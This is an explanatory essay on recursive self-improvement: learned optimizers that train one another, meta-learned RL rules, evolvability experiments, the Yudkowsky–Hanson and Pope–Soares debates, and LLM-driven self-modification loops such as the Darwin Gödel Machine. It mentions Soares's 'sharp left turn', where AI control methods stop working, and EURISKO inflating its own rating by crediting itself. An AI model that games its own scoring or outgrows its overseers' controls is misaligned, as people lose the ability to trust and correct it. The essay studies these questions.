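The idea of using gradient descent to adjust its own learning rate dates from 1999, and *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2017) revived it for modern networks. *Gradient Descent* (Chandra, Meijer and colleagues, 2019) automated the calculus and extended the method to the other settings of Adam, a popular hand-designed optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. In one test, gradient descent reached 77.5 percent accuracy with a fixed rate of 0.01 and 88.4 percent with a rate that started at 0.01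 and adjusted itself. Each step still took 16 milliseconds. Self-adjustment also raised Adam's accuracy from 91.1 to 92.7 percent.

The adjustment to the learning rate has its own step size, which another layer of gradient descent can adjust, and so on. Chandra and colleagues stacked such layers and found that with more layers, the results depended less on the step size a person chose for the top one.

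This is literal recursion, with no planning or self-knowledge, but it doesn't accelerate for long. When Chandra and colleagues trained from the start with a fixed learning rate of 0.145, the rate the self-adjusting run had ended with, accuracy was 88.8 percent, slightly higher than in the self-adjusting run. Once the tower had found a good learning rate, it brought no further improvement. It can also go wrong in the same way as a truncated meta-gradient, since it takes into account only one step ahead. And it can move a setting outside its valid range. The team had to add code to keep two of Adam's settings between 0 and 1.

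### A learning rule found by meta-gradients

Meta-gradients have also produced a whole learning rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. People usually write these rules, which specify what the agent should predict, such as how much reward an action will bring, and how it should change in response to its experience. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had already used meta-learning to find both parts together. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale in work published in *Nature* and described on the project page *disco rl*.

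Oh and colleagues replaced the hand-written learning rule with a neural network, called the meta-network, that defines the loss each agent minimizes. The agents also make extra predictions with no preassigned meaning. The meta-network starts as a random learning rule because its weights are random. Hundreds of agents then learn with it in parallel, each in its own environment. The system measures their performance, computes a meta-gradient, and uses it to change the meta-network in the direction that would have made the agents perform better.

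The team discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged on two other collections of games. They discovered another version, Disco103, by training on all three collections. They tested both on games not used to discover either version, including NetHack, a dungeon game drawn with text symbols, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Oh and colleagues report that the rules beat the best existing algorithms on some benchmarks and were competitive on others. They also report that the rules worked for agents with many more weights than the agents used in the discovery.

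The extra predictions carried information about coming events, such as large rewards and how uncertain the agent's later choices would be. So a loop without foresight produced a rule that gives agents a little foresight. This weakens any version of the argument that assumes foresight can come only from a designer who already has it.

However, the discovered rule trains agents, while a separate procedure that people designed trains the rule, so the result doesn't show a process that speeds itself up. Performance rose with the number and variety of environments and the amount of experience, all of which people supplied. The engineers also needed several techniques to make the meta-gradients practical to compute, including storing only some intermediate states.

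### Optimizers that train themselves

The most direct test of the argument is an experiment in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, a two-page paper by Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021). Someone normally has to choose an optimizer, such as Adam, to train a learned optimizer. Metz and colleagues instead let randomly initialized learned optimizers train one another.

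1. Create ten learned optimizers with random weights.
2. Give each of them an outer-optimizer, picked at random from the same ten, to update its weights.
3. Let each optimizer train models on many kinds of task, such as language modelling and image classification. After each stretch of steps, compute a gradient from the results and pass it to the outer-optimizer, which makes the change.
4. About every three hours, compare two of the ten on 100 tasks. Keep the weights of the better one, along with the outer-optimizer that was training it.
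5. Half of the time, try a different outer-optimizer from the population. One time in ten, choose a new stretch length of 200, 300, 400 or 800 steps.

Steps 4 and 5 are a form of population-based training, a method that copies successful members of a group and varies their settings. People wrote these steps, which stayed the same throughout the experiment. The experiment ran for ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, or about 13,700 core-years.

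At first the optimizers were random networks, so they learned slowly or diverged. After several days, some matched Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. These better optimizers were also doing the outer training, so it got faster. By the end, the population outperformed Adam with the learning rate tuned separately for each task. Metz and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop and call their system one of the first to accelerate its own learning by training itself.

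Nothing in this loop planned or had strategic self-awareness. A learned optimizer processes another learned optimizer like any other set of weights and gradients. Premise 3 of the argument, that a change gets no special credit for improving the improver, also partly fails here, because step 4 keeps an outer-optimizer whenever the optimizer it has been training wins a comparison.

It is unclear, though, how much of the acceleration came from the feedback. Learning curves often start slowly and then steepen under an ordinary optimizer too, and the experiment did not include a run in which Adam trained the same ten networks. The comparison with tuned Adam also covers only tasks from the training distribution.

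The 2020 paper by Metz and colleagues fills part of the gap. They first used Adam to train a learned optimizer on about 6,000 tasks, which took around 5,000 core-years. The table shows the learned optimizer's average loss (lower is better) on 100 new tasks of the same kinds, scaled to make the tasks comparable.

| Optimizer | Tuning runs for each task | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, one learning rate for all tasks | none | 0.262 |
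| Adam, learning rate tuned | 14 | 0.152 |
| Learned optimizer | none | 0.113 |
| Adam variant, settings from a ranked list | 10 | 0.086 |
| Adam variant, settings from a ranked list | 1,000 | 0.043 |

On average, the learned optimizer beat light tuning but lost to heavy tuning, because a minority of bad failures raised its average loss. Its median loss was 0.029, about the same as the 0.030 that 1,000 tuning runs achieved.

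Metz and colleagues then used this optimizer to train new learned optimizers from scratch, a task unlike any in its own training. For 10,000 outer steps, it did about as well as a carefully tuned Adam. After that, the new optimizers got worse and training diverged. The team suspected that the original optimizer needed training on longer runs, because its training tasks had also lasted 10,000 steps. The original optimizer also made no progress until the team limited the size of the gradients it received, as they had done for Adam.

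These results suggest a limit to the feedback in the 2021 experiment. Going from a random optimizer to one that trains its successor about as well as Adam does speeds up training a great deal, but a team that starts with Adam already has most of that speed. The 2021 paper reports no slowdown and no cause for one, so it isn't known what would have stopped the growth, or whether ten days were enough to reach the limit.

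### Bigger searches and simpler rules

Training *VeLO*, a later learned optimizer from Google (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), took far more computation, about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is a Google machine-learning chip). VeLO computes the update for each weight with a tiny network of four hidden units per layer. A larger network with a memory sets the tiny network's weights, using information such as recent gradients, the current loss and how much of the run remains. An evolution strategy trained both networks, running every model to the end of its training before scoring the result.

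The team tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each of which takes under an hour on one chip. They measured how many steps Adam with a tuned learning rate needed to match the loss VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. Adam needed more steps on every task, more than four times as many on about half of them, and more than 16 times as many on 14 percent. VeLO also usually beat a strong variant of Adam that had been tuned with 1,000 runs per task.

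VeLO was scored only on the final loss, so it sometimes lets the loss level off or even rise during a run if that leads to a lower final loss. A hill climber would reject such a step. The two-weight model in the first section needed a planner to accept changes that do harm at first, but here an evolution strategy found a rule that accepts them by scoring whole runs. The rule does not search over future steps, and the outer loop does not predict more than one step ahead. Scoring results over a longer period can therefore partly replace planning, if the outer loop can complete enough runs.

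If VeLO's steps took no longer than Adam's, a fourfold speed-up would save three-quarters of the computation. The savings would make up for the 4,000 TPU-months once VeLO had replaced about 5,300 TPU-months of Adam training. But VeLO must be given the total number of steps in advance, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out. And according to *Celo2* (2026), which presents a later learned optimizer, VeLO failed on models with more than 600 million weights, where savings would matter most.

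Other researchers searched for training methods in the form of short programs, without a meta-gradient. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) started from empty programs, changed them at random and periodically kept those that scored best. On simple tasks, this blind search produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, a much less blind method. When it started from an existing algorithm, it added features that suited the task, such as a falling learning rate when fast convergence was important. However, gradient descent improved only the models, and the search still generated programs through random changes.

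Program search also found Lion, an optimizer that Google has used in its system for search advertising. Like many optimizers, Lion keeps a running average of past gradients, but it uses only the signs, so it moves every weight by the same amount. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), the paper that introduced Lion, reports that it needs less memory than Adam and trains language models as well or better, though in some settings the gains are small or statistically insignificant.

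The search for Lion was expensive. It started from hand-written optimizers and still had to evaluate 30,000 programs in a single run, according to *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025). That paper leaves such searches out of its experiments because each evaluation in reinforcement learning would require a costly simulation. A later evolutionary search, in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at updates based on signs. It scored candidates on runs of only 500 steps, and the paper warns that some of the resulting settings may suit short runs in particular. (Searches in which a language model writes the programs have a different proposal distribution and come up in a later section.)

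### Learned optimizers in 2026

Learned optimizers now take far less compute to make. Meta-training took roughly 2.9 million chip-hours for VeLO and 4.5 GPU-hours for Celo2, a ratio of about 650,000, though this is only a rough guide because the chips differ. *Celo2* reports that its optimizer still trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a task about a million times larger than those it learned from, and beat both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW, the version of Adam most common in language modelling.

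*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) improved Celo2 further with a method called ELO, which trained the optimizer on four small image tasks using networks with a single layer of 32 units. The optimizer then beat well-tuned AdamW on every larger task tested, including language modelling. But Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, achieved the lowest loss in language modelling.

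Long runs remain difficult. When ELO resumed saved runs too aggressively, the meta-gradients got larger and their noise grew faster than their signal. Having the optimizer also imitate an expert stabilized training. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports more success with long runs. Its optimizer was trained on runs of 160 steps and then trained language models for 100,000 steps, 625 times as long, though it didn't update the layers that turn text into numbers and back.

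By October 2026, learned optimizers could compete with good hand-designed ones at moderate scale. People made most of the progress from VeLO to Celo2 by redesigning the optimizers and how they were trained. Self-training is also easier to test again, because a team could now train many generations of optimizers with less compute than VeLO's single generation took.

### How far the feedback could go

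Self-training produces lasting acceleration only if each generation keeps shortening the next one's training time by a large enough fraction. Suppose it takes 100 days to train a learned optimizer, which then trains its successor. If every generation halves the training time, the sequence runs 100, 50, 25 and so on, and any number of generations fits into 200 days. If the savings instead shrink by half each time, from 50 percent to 25 to 12.5, the training time levels off at about 29 days. That is a 3.5-fold speed-up in total, and most of it comes from the early generations.

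The evidence so far looks more like the second case. The 2021 population started from random networks, sped up its own training, and ended somewhat ahead of Adam with a tuned learning rate. The 2020 experiment, which started from a good learned optimizer, showed no clear advantage over Adam and then broke down. So a loop without self-knowledge did accelerate, but the results range from useless to slightly better than Adam, a method published in 2014.

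That range refutes the claim that a process without foresight can't speed itself up at all, but refuting step 4 would take a sharp speed-up that lasts. The 2021 speed-up lasted days, and a single experiment that short can't show whether it would have continued.

There are also reasons to expect such a loop to stop improving. A better outer-optimizer makes each outer step more effective, but each step still requires training models for hundreds of steps, so the number of trials per day hardly changes. The optimizer's architecture, its inputs, the training tasks and the score also stay fixed, and the loop can improve only what the score measures. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), an optimizer trained to reduce training loss did so faster than existing methods, but the models it trained performed poorly on new data. Someone outside the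 loop had to notice this and change the score.

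## What does natural selection show about search without foresight?

Natural selection is by far the longest test of a search without foresight. It has run for nearly four billion years, compared with ten days for the learned optimizers that trained one another. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and those that help an organism leave more descendants tend to spread. This process has produced eyes, immune systems and human brains. People disagree about whether it has also become better at searching, and about what its history implies for AI.

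### Yudkowsky's two levels

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky separates the object level, which is what a search produces, from the meta level, which is the search procedure. In biology, cats and butterflies are on the object level, and the meta level is a cycle of mutation, recombination and selection. A cat is far more complicated than the cycle that produced it, but a better cat doesn't change how the cycle works. Yudkowsky calls the meta level "protected" because the products of the search almost never alter it, with cells, DNA and sex as rare exceptions.

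Animal brains also search for solutions, but for most of their history the results didn't last. What a cat learns over its life is lost when it dies. A beaver builds dams, but it didn't invent the dam and can't work out how to build a beehive. Human brains can produce a much wider range of things, and language and writing let their results accumulate. Humans can also plan. Yudkowsky writes that natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

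Yudkowsky holds that the pressure from selection was roughly constant, but that its products improved at an accelerating rate even before planners arrived, because each innovation made others possible. *Life's Story Continues* allows for exponential acceleration with no change to the meta level, since an organism with more genes has more places where an improvement could occur. This makes his argument much weaker support for step 4, which says that any speed-up stays slow until a planner with self-knowledge appears. He concludes that a system able to redesign its whole search procedure would accelerate even more.

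Yudkowsky divides the speed of a search into three parts: how good the nearby options are, how many resources the search has, and how efficiently it uses them. These roughly match the factors in the improvement rate, with population size in place of trials per day. He guessed, without doing the mathematics, that the speed of evolution might grow with the logarithm of population size. A simple model supports this guess. If N useful mutations arise at once, and their benefits follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 percent, the best one has an average benefit of about 2.9 percent when N is 10 and 14.4 percent when N is a million. So with 100,000 times as many mutations, the benefit of the best one is only about five times as large.

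Yudkowsky also argues against premise 2, that helpful changes grow rarer. He says that selection on our ancestors was roughly constant and didn't need exponentially more time for each further step toward human intelligence. This is weak evidence, because there is no agreed unit for measuring those steps, and because only a lineage in which the steps continued would have produced anyone able to ask the question.

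Yudkowsky's support for premise 3 is stronger. Selection doesn't favor a mutation today because it would speed up evolution a thousand generations from now, so the mutation is likely to disappear unless it also helps its carriers within a generation or two. He thinks this is why changes to the meta level are so rare, even though a biologist could quickly think of several good ones.

### Cascades, cycles and insight

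If selection pressure was constant, something else must explain the sudden changes in the history of life. Yudkowsky proposes three mechanisms in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008).

In a cascade, one improvement leads to a different one. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then records of debts, and then writing. Farming also produced surpluses that could support specialists. Yudkowsky suspects that something similar happened earlier, when modelling other members of the group led to self-modelling, language and politics. The search stayed at the same speed, but it had reached a region where good changes were close together.

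In a cycle, the output of a process feeds back into the same process. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9994, one fission leads to about 1,700 in total before the chain dies out. If k is about a tenth of a percent higher, at 1.0006, as it was in Fermi's reactor, the chain keeps growing until someone stops it. The reactor's neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold.

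Self-improvement is less regular than fission, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, because nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each round needs a new idea, and later ideas may be worse than earlier ones. It still makes sense to ask whether one improvement leads, on average, to more or less than one further improvement of the same size.

An insight is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did. Natural selection has produced a few similarly general things, such as the ribosome, which assembles proteins in cells. When the ribosome evolved, it could make many more kinds of protein than cells were using. But selection usually produces solutions to special cases. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. They may never evolve general addition, because the special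 cases eventually cover almost everything they need.

Of the three, only human insight requires anything like understanding. A cascade requires improvements that lie near one another, and a cycle requires a k above 1. So by Yudkowsky's own account, a search without foresight can speed up abruptly in two ways.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson read Yudkowsky's theory as predicting that the largest accelerations in history came from new kinds of search, such as natural selection and human culture, and the next largest from changes to how those searches work. He compared this with five major events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), filamentous bacteria (3.5), single-celled organisms with complex cells (1.8), ones that reproduce sexually (1.1) and animals (0.6). Perhaps two of the five changed how selection works. Hanson also pointed out that the arrival of humans,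 farming and industry changed growth rates by similar amounts, although only the arrival of humans brought a new kind of search.

Hanson also disputed the causes of past accelerations. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Hanson thinks farming began when people had accumulated enough knowledge of plants and animals to live in one place. He asked why we should expect a change to the search procedure to cause a future acceleration if such changes didn't cause the past ones.

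Yudkowsky replied that growth is the wrong thing to measure. If a new type of wolf uses 10 percent more energy and is 20 percent better at hunting, it may replace the old type, yet the same territory will then support fewer wolves. He would rather measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. This is a reasonable objection to Hanson's figures, but Yudkowsky has no historical record of replacement times to test his theory against, which is the main reason it has not been refuted.

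Hanson also objected that the ability to change oneself doesn't bring the wisdom to do it well. In separate posts later that year, he asked whether a small team could overtake the rest of the world by improving its own tools. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and by 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing. The team could plan and knew exactly what it was trying to improve, but it never became radically productive, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this is because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, while Yudkowsky thinks the tools did too little to help the team make better tools. Under either explanation, the team had planning and self-knowledge but didn't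 speed up sharply, which is consistent with step 4.

Other critics deny that evolution lacks recursion. A reader of *Life's Story Continues* argued that when females choose their mates, their brains affect which genes build the next generation of brains. The reader also disputed Yudkowsky's point about distant payoffs, because long-term benefits often consist of many short-term ones. For instance, parasites adapt to their hosts, so parents whose offspring vary more may gain an advantage within a single generation.

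### How selection can change its own search

Biologists call the capacity to generate useful variation evolvability. Evolutionary biologists have recognized a need to explain this capacity and how it evolves since the 1990s, according to a review by Pelabon and colleagues (2025). Three examples show how evolvability affects the search.

- Sex can bring useful mutations together. If two such mutations appear in different bacteria that don't exchange genes, their descendants compete, and one of the mutations usually disappears unless it arises again in the winning line. In a sexual species, one descendant can inherit both.
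- Mutation rates can change. A gene that raises the mutation rate can spread along with the useful mutations it causes, although it causes more harmful ones as well.
- Development can be modular, so that a mutation affects one part of the body and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a mutation has an even chance of harming each trait it touches. If it touches ten traits, it harms none of them about once in 1,000 times. If it touches only one, it does no harm half the time.

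None of these requires foresight, but each has to spread before its long-term benefits arrive. This is easiest in organisms that reproduce by dividing, because a gene that affects mutation then stays with the mutations it produces and spreads when they do. Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed* that in a long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, the most successful strains had the greatest potential for further adaptation.

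### Bacteria that evolved to mutate in the right place

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, tested whether selection could also direct mutations toward useful results. They worked with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can switch by mutation between two forms, only one of which produces cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of the liquid it grows in. Each form creates conditions that favour the other.

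The team required bacteria to switch back and forth between the forms, using four populations of eight lineages each. After each period of growth, they looked for colonies of the required form and used a single colony to start the next period. If a lineage had produced none, it died out, and a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place. Without this replacement, all four populations would have died out early.

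In two of the populations, a DNA-repair gene broke, which raised the mutation rate across the whole genome 300-fold in one and 350-fold in the other. Another population suffered a mass extinction at the 48th switch. The remaining population went through 80 switches over 720 days of growth. Its overall mutation rate didn't change, but one gene became extremely prone to a particular kind of mutation.

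The gene contains a sequence of seven DNA letters that a cell sometimes duplicates by accident when copying its DNA. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble everything after them and disable the gene, which switches the bacterium to the mat-building form. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene and switches the bacterium back. Adding two more copies also repairs it, because the total of 21 extra letters is a multiple of three. The more copies of the sequence there are, the more often the cell makes these errors.

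| Stage | Rate of these mutations, compared with the original bacterium |
|---|---|
| Common ancestor of the final lineages, no extra copy | 3 times |
| One extra copy | about 450 times |
| Five extra copies | more than 10,000 times |

How this arrangement evolved matters for premise 3. By the 41st switch, the gene and the region just before it had collected 24 mutations, each of which had caused a switch that the lineage needed at the time. Several worked by making the cell use the gene more heavily, up to 30 times as much as in the original bacterium, and heavier use also makes copying errors more likely. So each mutation helped the lineage immediately, and the better search was a side effect. Once such side effects differed between lineages, the replacement rule could select for them. Bacteria that inherited the first extra copy were about five times as likely to survive the next switch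 as those that had switched by other mutations.

Barnett and colleagues then started 32 new lineages from a bacterium with one extra copy, cut the population size by a factor of 30 and allowed only a day for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these died out at the second. Those that gained copies survived. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16. The original experiment was about half over before the common ancestor of the successful lineages appeared. The later refinement took only days, though selection was much harsher.

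In this experiment, a search without foresight changed its own proposal distribution by a huge factor. Premise 3 fails for any outer loop that judges a change by what its descendants achieve, as this experiment did. But survival changed far less than the mutation rate did. As switches through the repeated sequence became common, the extinction rate fell from 26 to 10 percent per switch. At those rates, a lineage's chance of surviving ten switches in a row would rise from about 5 to 35 percent. Barnett and colleagues think more extreme mutation rates brought little extra benefit in the main experiment because the large cultures already produced plenty of mutations.

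The improvement was also narrow. It helped the bacteria produce two forms that they needed repeatedly, and it evolved in one of four populations, under rules that the team calls contrived. It did have some benefit beyond the switch. Of the bacteria that switched from the mat-building form through the repeated sequence, 21 percent also carried another mutation, compared with 6 percent of those that switched in other ways. Some of these extra mutations were useful, probably because bacteria that switched early had more time to adapt.

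The paper attributes the appearance of foresight to a history of repeated encounters with the same conditions. The Max Planck Society's press release about the experiment, *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), presents the results less cautiously, as a challenge to the view that evolution operates without foresight. The bacteria would have had no such history to help them if the team had suddenly required a form they had never produced, whereas a planner could at least have tried to work out how to reach it.

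### Is gradient descent like evolution?

In AI, evolution could correspond to the weight-update loop, which shapes a model as selection shapes a species. Or it could correspond to the outer loop, in which case the weight-update loop is more like one animal's learning during its lifetime.

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, built the second arrangement. They trained each network briefly by gradient descent and then scored it. To make the next generation, they took the weights that the best-scoring networks had before training and added some noise, so no network inherited what its parent had learned. On a small task of matching items to their attributes, an ordinary network needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the target. After 4,000 generations of selection, a network needed 148, although before training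 it was no better at the task than the networks selection began with.

This fits what happened with VeLO in the previous section, where an outer loop that scored the results of training favoured faster learning. It also takes a lot of computation to save about 1,450 passes, and is only worthwhile if many later runs can start from the same weights. The journal *eLife* published the paper but assessed its evidence as incomplete.

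Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to go through a "sharp left turn", in which capabilities suddenly jump across many fields while the methods that kept earlier systems under control stop working. According to Pope's reply to *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Soares holds that something general about optimization caused the jump in human abilities and will cause another in AI. Evolution slowly built brains, which then improved human abilities much faster than evolution could. Gradient descent might likewise build something inside a model that improves the model's abilities faster than gradient descent does.

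Pope thinks the jump in human abilities had a cause that AI training lacks. Before culture, he argues, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died, and only its genes carried over. Culture began to preserve some of that learning. He estimates that a human brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years, in the time evolution takes one step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The estimate rests on a guess that one update in a brain equals one step of selection, but even if it is wrong by a factor of 1,000, culture would still be much faster.

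Training stores what an AI model learns in its weights, so AI developers don't waste learning in this way. They don't delete a model after billions of training steps just to make one small adjustment to its design. Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up quickly if AI contributes to AI research or seeks out its own training data. He expects these jumps to be smaller than the human one, and he sees no reason to expect a sudden gain in generality without a matching expansion of the training data.

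### Objections to Pope

Mowshowitz objects that Pope treats the human case as no evidence. If civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely take that as a sign that AI might develop gradually too. So its quick development must be at least some evidence that AI might not.

How strongly the human jump supports a general tendency for optimization to produce jumps depends on how likely it was without that tendency. Pope puts this probability near 1 because he thinks wasted learning fully explains the jump, so on his view the human case is no evidence for the tendency. Suppose instead that the jump had a 90 percent chance of happening with the tendency and a 30 percent chance without it. Someone who began with 20 percent confidence in the tendency should raise that to about 43 percent.

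Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's two routes to a fast speed-up closely resemble culture. Humans improved by learning to teach one another and by producing better material to learn from, and an AI that does AI research or gathers its own training data would be doing much the same. If such an AI worked at a researcher's level but much faster and in many copies, Mowshowitz sees no reason why progress couldn't speed up by orders of magnitude. Pope replies that the causes behind human evolution and AI development are arranged so differently that we can learn little from similarities between their outcomes.

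Another objection, from biology, is that animals passed on some of what they learned before human culture existed. Young animals imitate their parents, and in parts of a monkey's brain about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action. Monkeys therefore already have a good way to copy behaviour. If preserving learning was so valuable, it is odd that they never used this ability as humans did.

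One possible explanation is that imitation passes on how to do something but not why it works, which makes the technique hard to improve. Another is that the human jump began when ideas started to spread faster than people forgot them. Culture would then have become a second evolutionary search, starting much as a chain reaction does when a reactor's k rises above 1. This version makes sudden jumps more plausible than Pope's does, because a small change could have started the process. Nobody knows enough about early human culture to decide between them.

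Pope's comparison is also incomplete on the AI side, because a model can learn while running as well as during training. It keeps what it learns in training, but if someone explains a new idea to a language model in one conversation, the model doesn't normally know it in the next unless somebody saves the idea or trains on it. This loss is a small version of the waste Pope attributes to evolution. It is less of an obstacle than death was for animals, because developers can store a model's useful outputs and train its successor on them.

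The human case is also evidence against part of step 4. People developed farming, writing and steam engines before Charles Darwin published his theory of natural selection in 1859, so human progress accelerated enormously before people knew what process had built their brains. They did know that they could learn and teach, which may be the kind of self-knowledge that matters, but it falls short of strategic self-awareness.

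### Jumps between gradient steps

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues that the disagreement depends on which part of an AI system does the learning. Suppose gradient descent produces a model that learns and plans by itself, and the model runs for the equivalent of a billion seconds (about 32 years) between weight updates. Almost all the progress could happen while the model is running, so a sharp left turn could take place between two updates. The updates would still be slow and made without foresight, but their speed would no longer limit the system's progress.

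Byrnes thinks this is unlikely. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad, human-like ability), he proposes a different comparison, in which the human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. Engineers, who can plan, then take the place of evolution.

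Byrnes's reason is that automated search is good at designing some things and bad at others. It works well for an image classifier, which is quick to run and needs an enormous amount of detail about what trucks and cats look like. A learning algorithm may take weeks to run and rests on a few simple principles, so people are better placed to design it. He adds that people wrote every well-known learning algorithm, and that automated search has mostly just adjusted the algorithms' settings.

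The evidence for this last point is weaker now that Oh and colleagues have used meta-gradients to discover a learning rule and researchers have developed learned optimizers such as Celo2. But people designed the networks that represent these rules and the procedures that trained those networks, so automated search was not the lead designer in Byrnes's sense.

Today's language models fit neither picture neatly. People wrote gradient descent, which puts most of a model's lasting knowledge into its weights. But the model can also learn from the text in front of it, and an agent built on it can keep notes. In ordinary training on text, only the change in the weights carries over from one gradient step to the next. A large improvement between steps would require the model to run for long periods, keep what it works out, and have enough judgment to discard its mistakes.

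Byrnes expects a transition of this general kind. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in about 100,000 years with much the same brains, and he thinks AI systems will eventually be able to build up knowledge on their own in a similar way. But he doubts the whole change would fit into a single training run.

### Observations that would separate these views

A smooth rise in ability from one model to the next can't show which of these views is right, because all of them are consistent with such a rise until a threshold is crossed.

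| Observation | View it would support |
|---|---|
| A model with fixed weights keeps getting better at unfamiliar tasks the longer it runs | A jump could happen between gradient steps |
| Ability rises suddenly in many fields, although the training data has not become broader | Soares's general tendency toward jumps |
| New abilities appear only after developers add data that covers them | Pope's account |
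| Automated search designs the learning algorithms of the best systems, and engineers can't explain how they work | Evolution as a good comparison, against Byrnes |
| Bacteria selected on changing targets become better at reaching targets they have never met | Selection can improve its search in general, against premise 3 |

Researchers could test the first of these directly by freezing a model's weights, having many copies work on new problems in rounds, and letting the copies in each round read the notes from the previous one. They would then measure how much each round adds compared with the round before. If each round adds 80 percent as much as the last, the total gain levels off at five times the gain from the first round. If each round adds at least as much as the last, the total keeps growing, and the model is improving without help from the loop that trained it.

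## Do language models that propose the changes search with foresight?

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began building EURISKO, a program whose rules of thumb could write and edit one another. Rules that led to good results gained higher ratings and ran more often. In 1981 Lenat used the program to design a fleet of warships that won a national tournament of the game *Traveller*, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit. EURISKO also wrote a rule that earned a top rating by finding valuable rules and listing itself as one of their creators.

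EURISKO eventually stalled. In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown suggested a reason by comparing it with Lenat's earlier program, AM. AM's mathematical concepts took up only a few lines of code each, so a small edit often turned one meaningful concept into another. EURISKO could edit its own improver, but its rules were longer, and similar edits usually turned them into nonsense.

Language models are much better at proposing useful edits, because they have learned from an enormous amount of working code. If they can also predict what their edits will do, then the argument's premise 1, that the loop proposes changes without foresight, is false for loops that use them. A good result at the end of a search doesn't show that they can, because a search can end well even with mediocre proposals if a test discards the bad ones.

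### A model proposes and a test decides

A typical loop has four steps.

1. Choose a program from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Give it to a language model, often with a record of something it got wrong, and have the model write a change.
3. Run the changed program on a set of tasks and score it.
4. Add it to the archive if it works well enough, and return to step 1.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, runs a loop like this with Gemini models as the proposers. One of its targets was the code that trains Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which sped them up by 23 percent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. So a language model helped to speed up the training of its own family, but only slightly, since it would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent to halve the training time.

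The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies the loop to the agent that writes the code. An agent here is a language model plus the software that gives it tools and instructions. The loop changes the software and leaves the model's weights frozen. On SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent over 80 rounds. The experiment used two models that are now old, OpenAI's o1 to diagnose the failures and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the code.

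*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) describes how the system chooses an agent to modify. Each agent in the archive has a weight of σ(10(s − 0.5))/(1 + c), where s is its score, c is its number of children, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A new agent that scores 50 percent is therefore about ten times as likely to become the next parent as a new agent that scores 20 percent, but it loses this advantage after nine children, so weaker agents still get chosen as parents.

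### Do the edits repair the failures that prompted them?

In most rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. The language model o1 reads the log of that failure, including the results of tests hidden from the agent, and proposes an improvement, and the coding agent makes the edit. Because the choice is random, it allows a clean test of whether edits are directed at the failure o1 sees. If that failure has no influence on what the edit repairs, the edit should repair it no more often than it repairs the parent's other failures. Rong He borrowed the idea for this test from a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or regardless of it.

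Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves four of them. If targeting a task made no difference, the targeted task would have a 10 percent chance of being among the four. Adding up these chances over the 145 edits that allow the comparison gives 16.4 expected repairs, but only 12 edits repaired their targets. The edits repaired 8.3 percent of their targets and 11.6 percent of the parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 points (95 percent confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). In the main SWE-bench run, none of 23 edits repaired its target, although about three repairs would be expected by chance.

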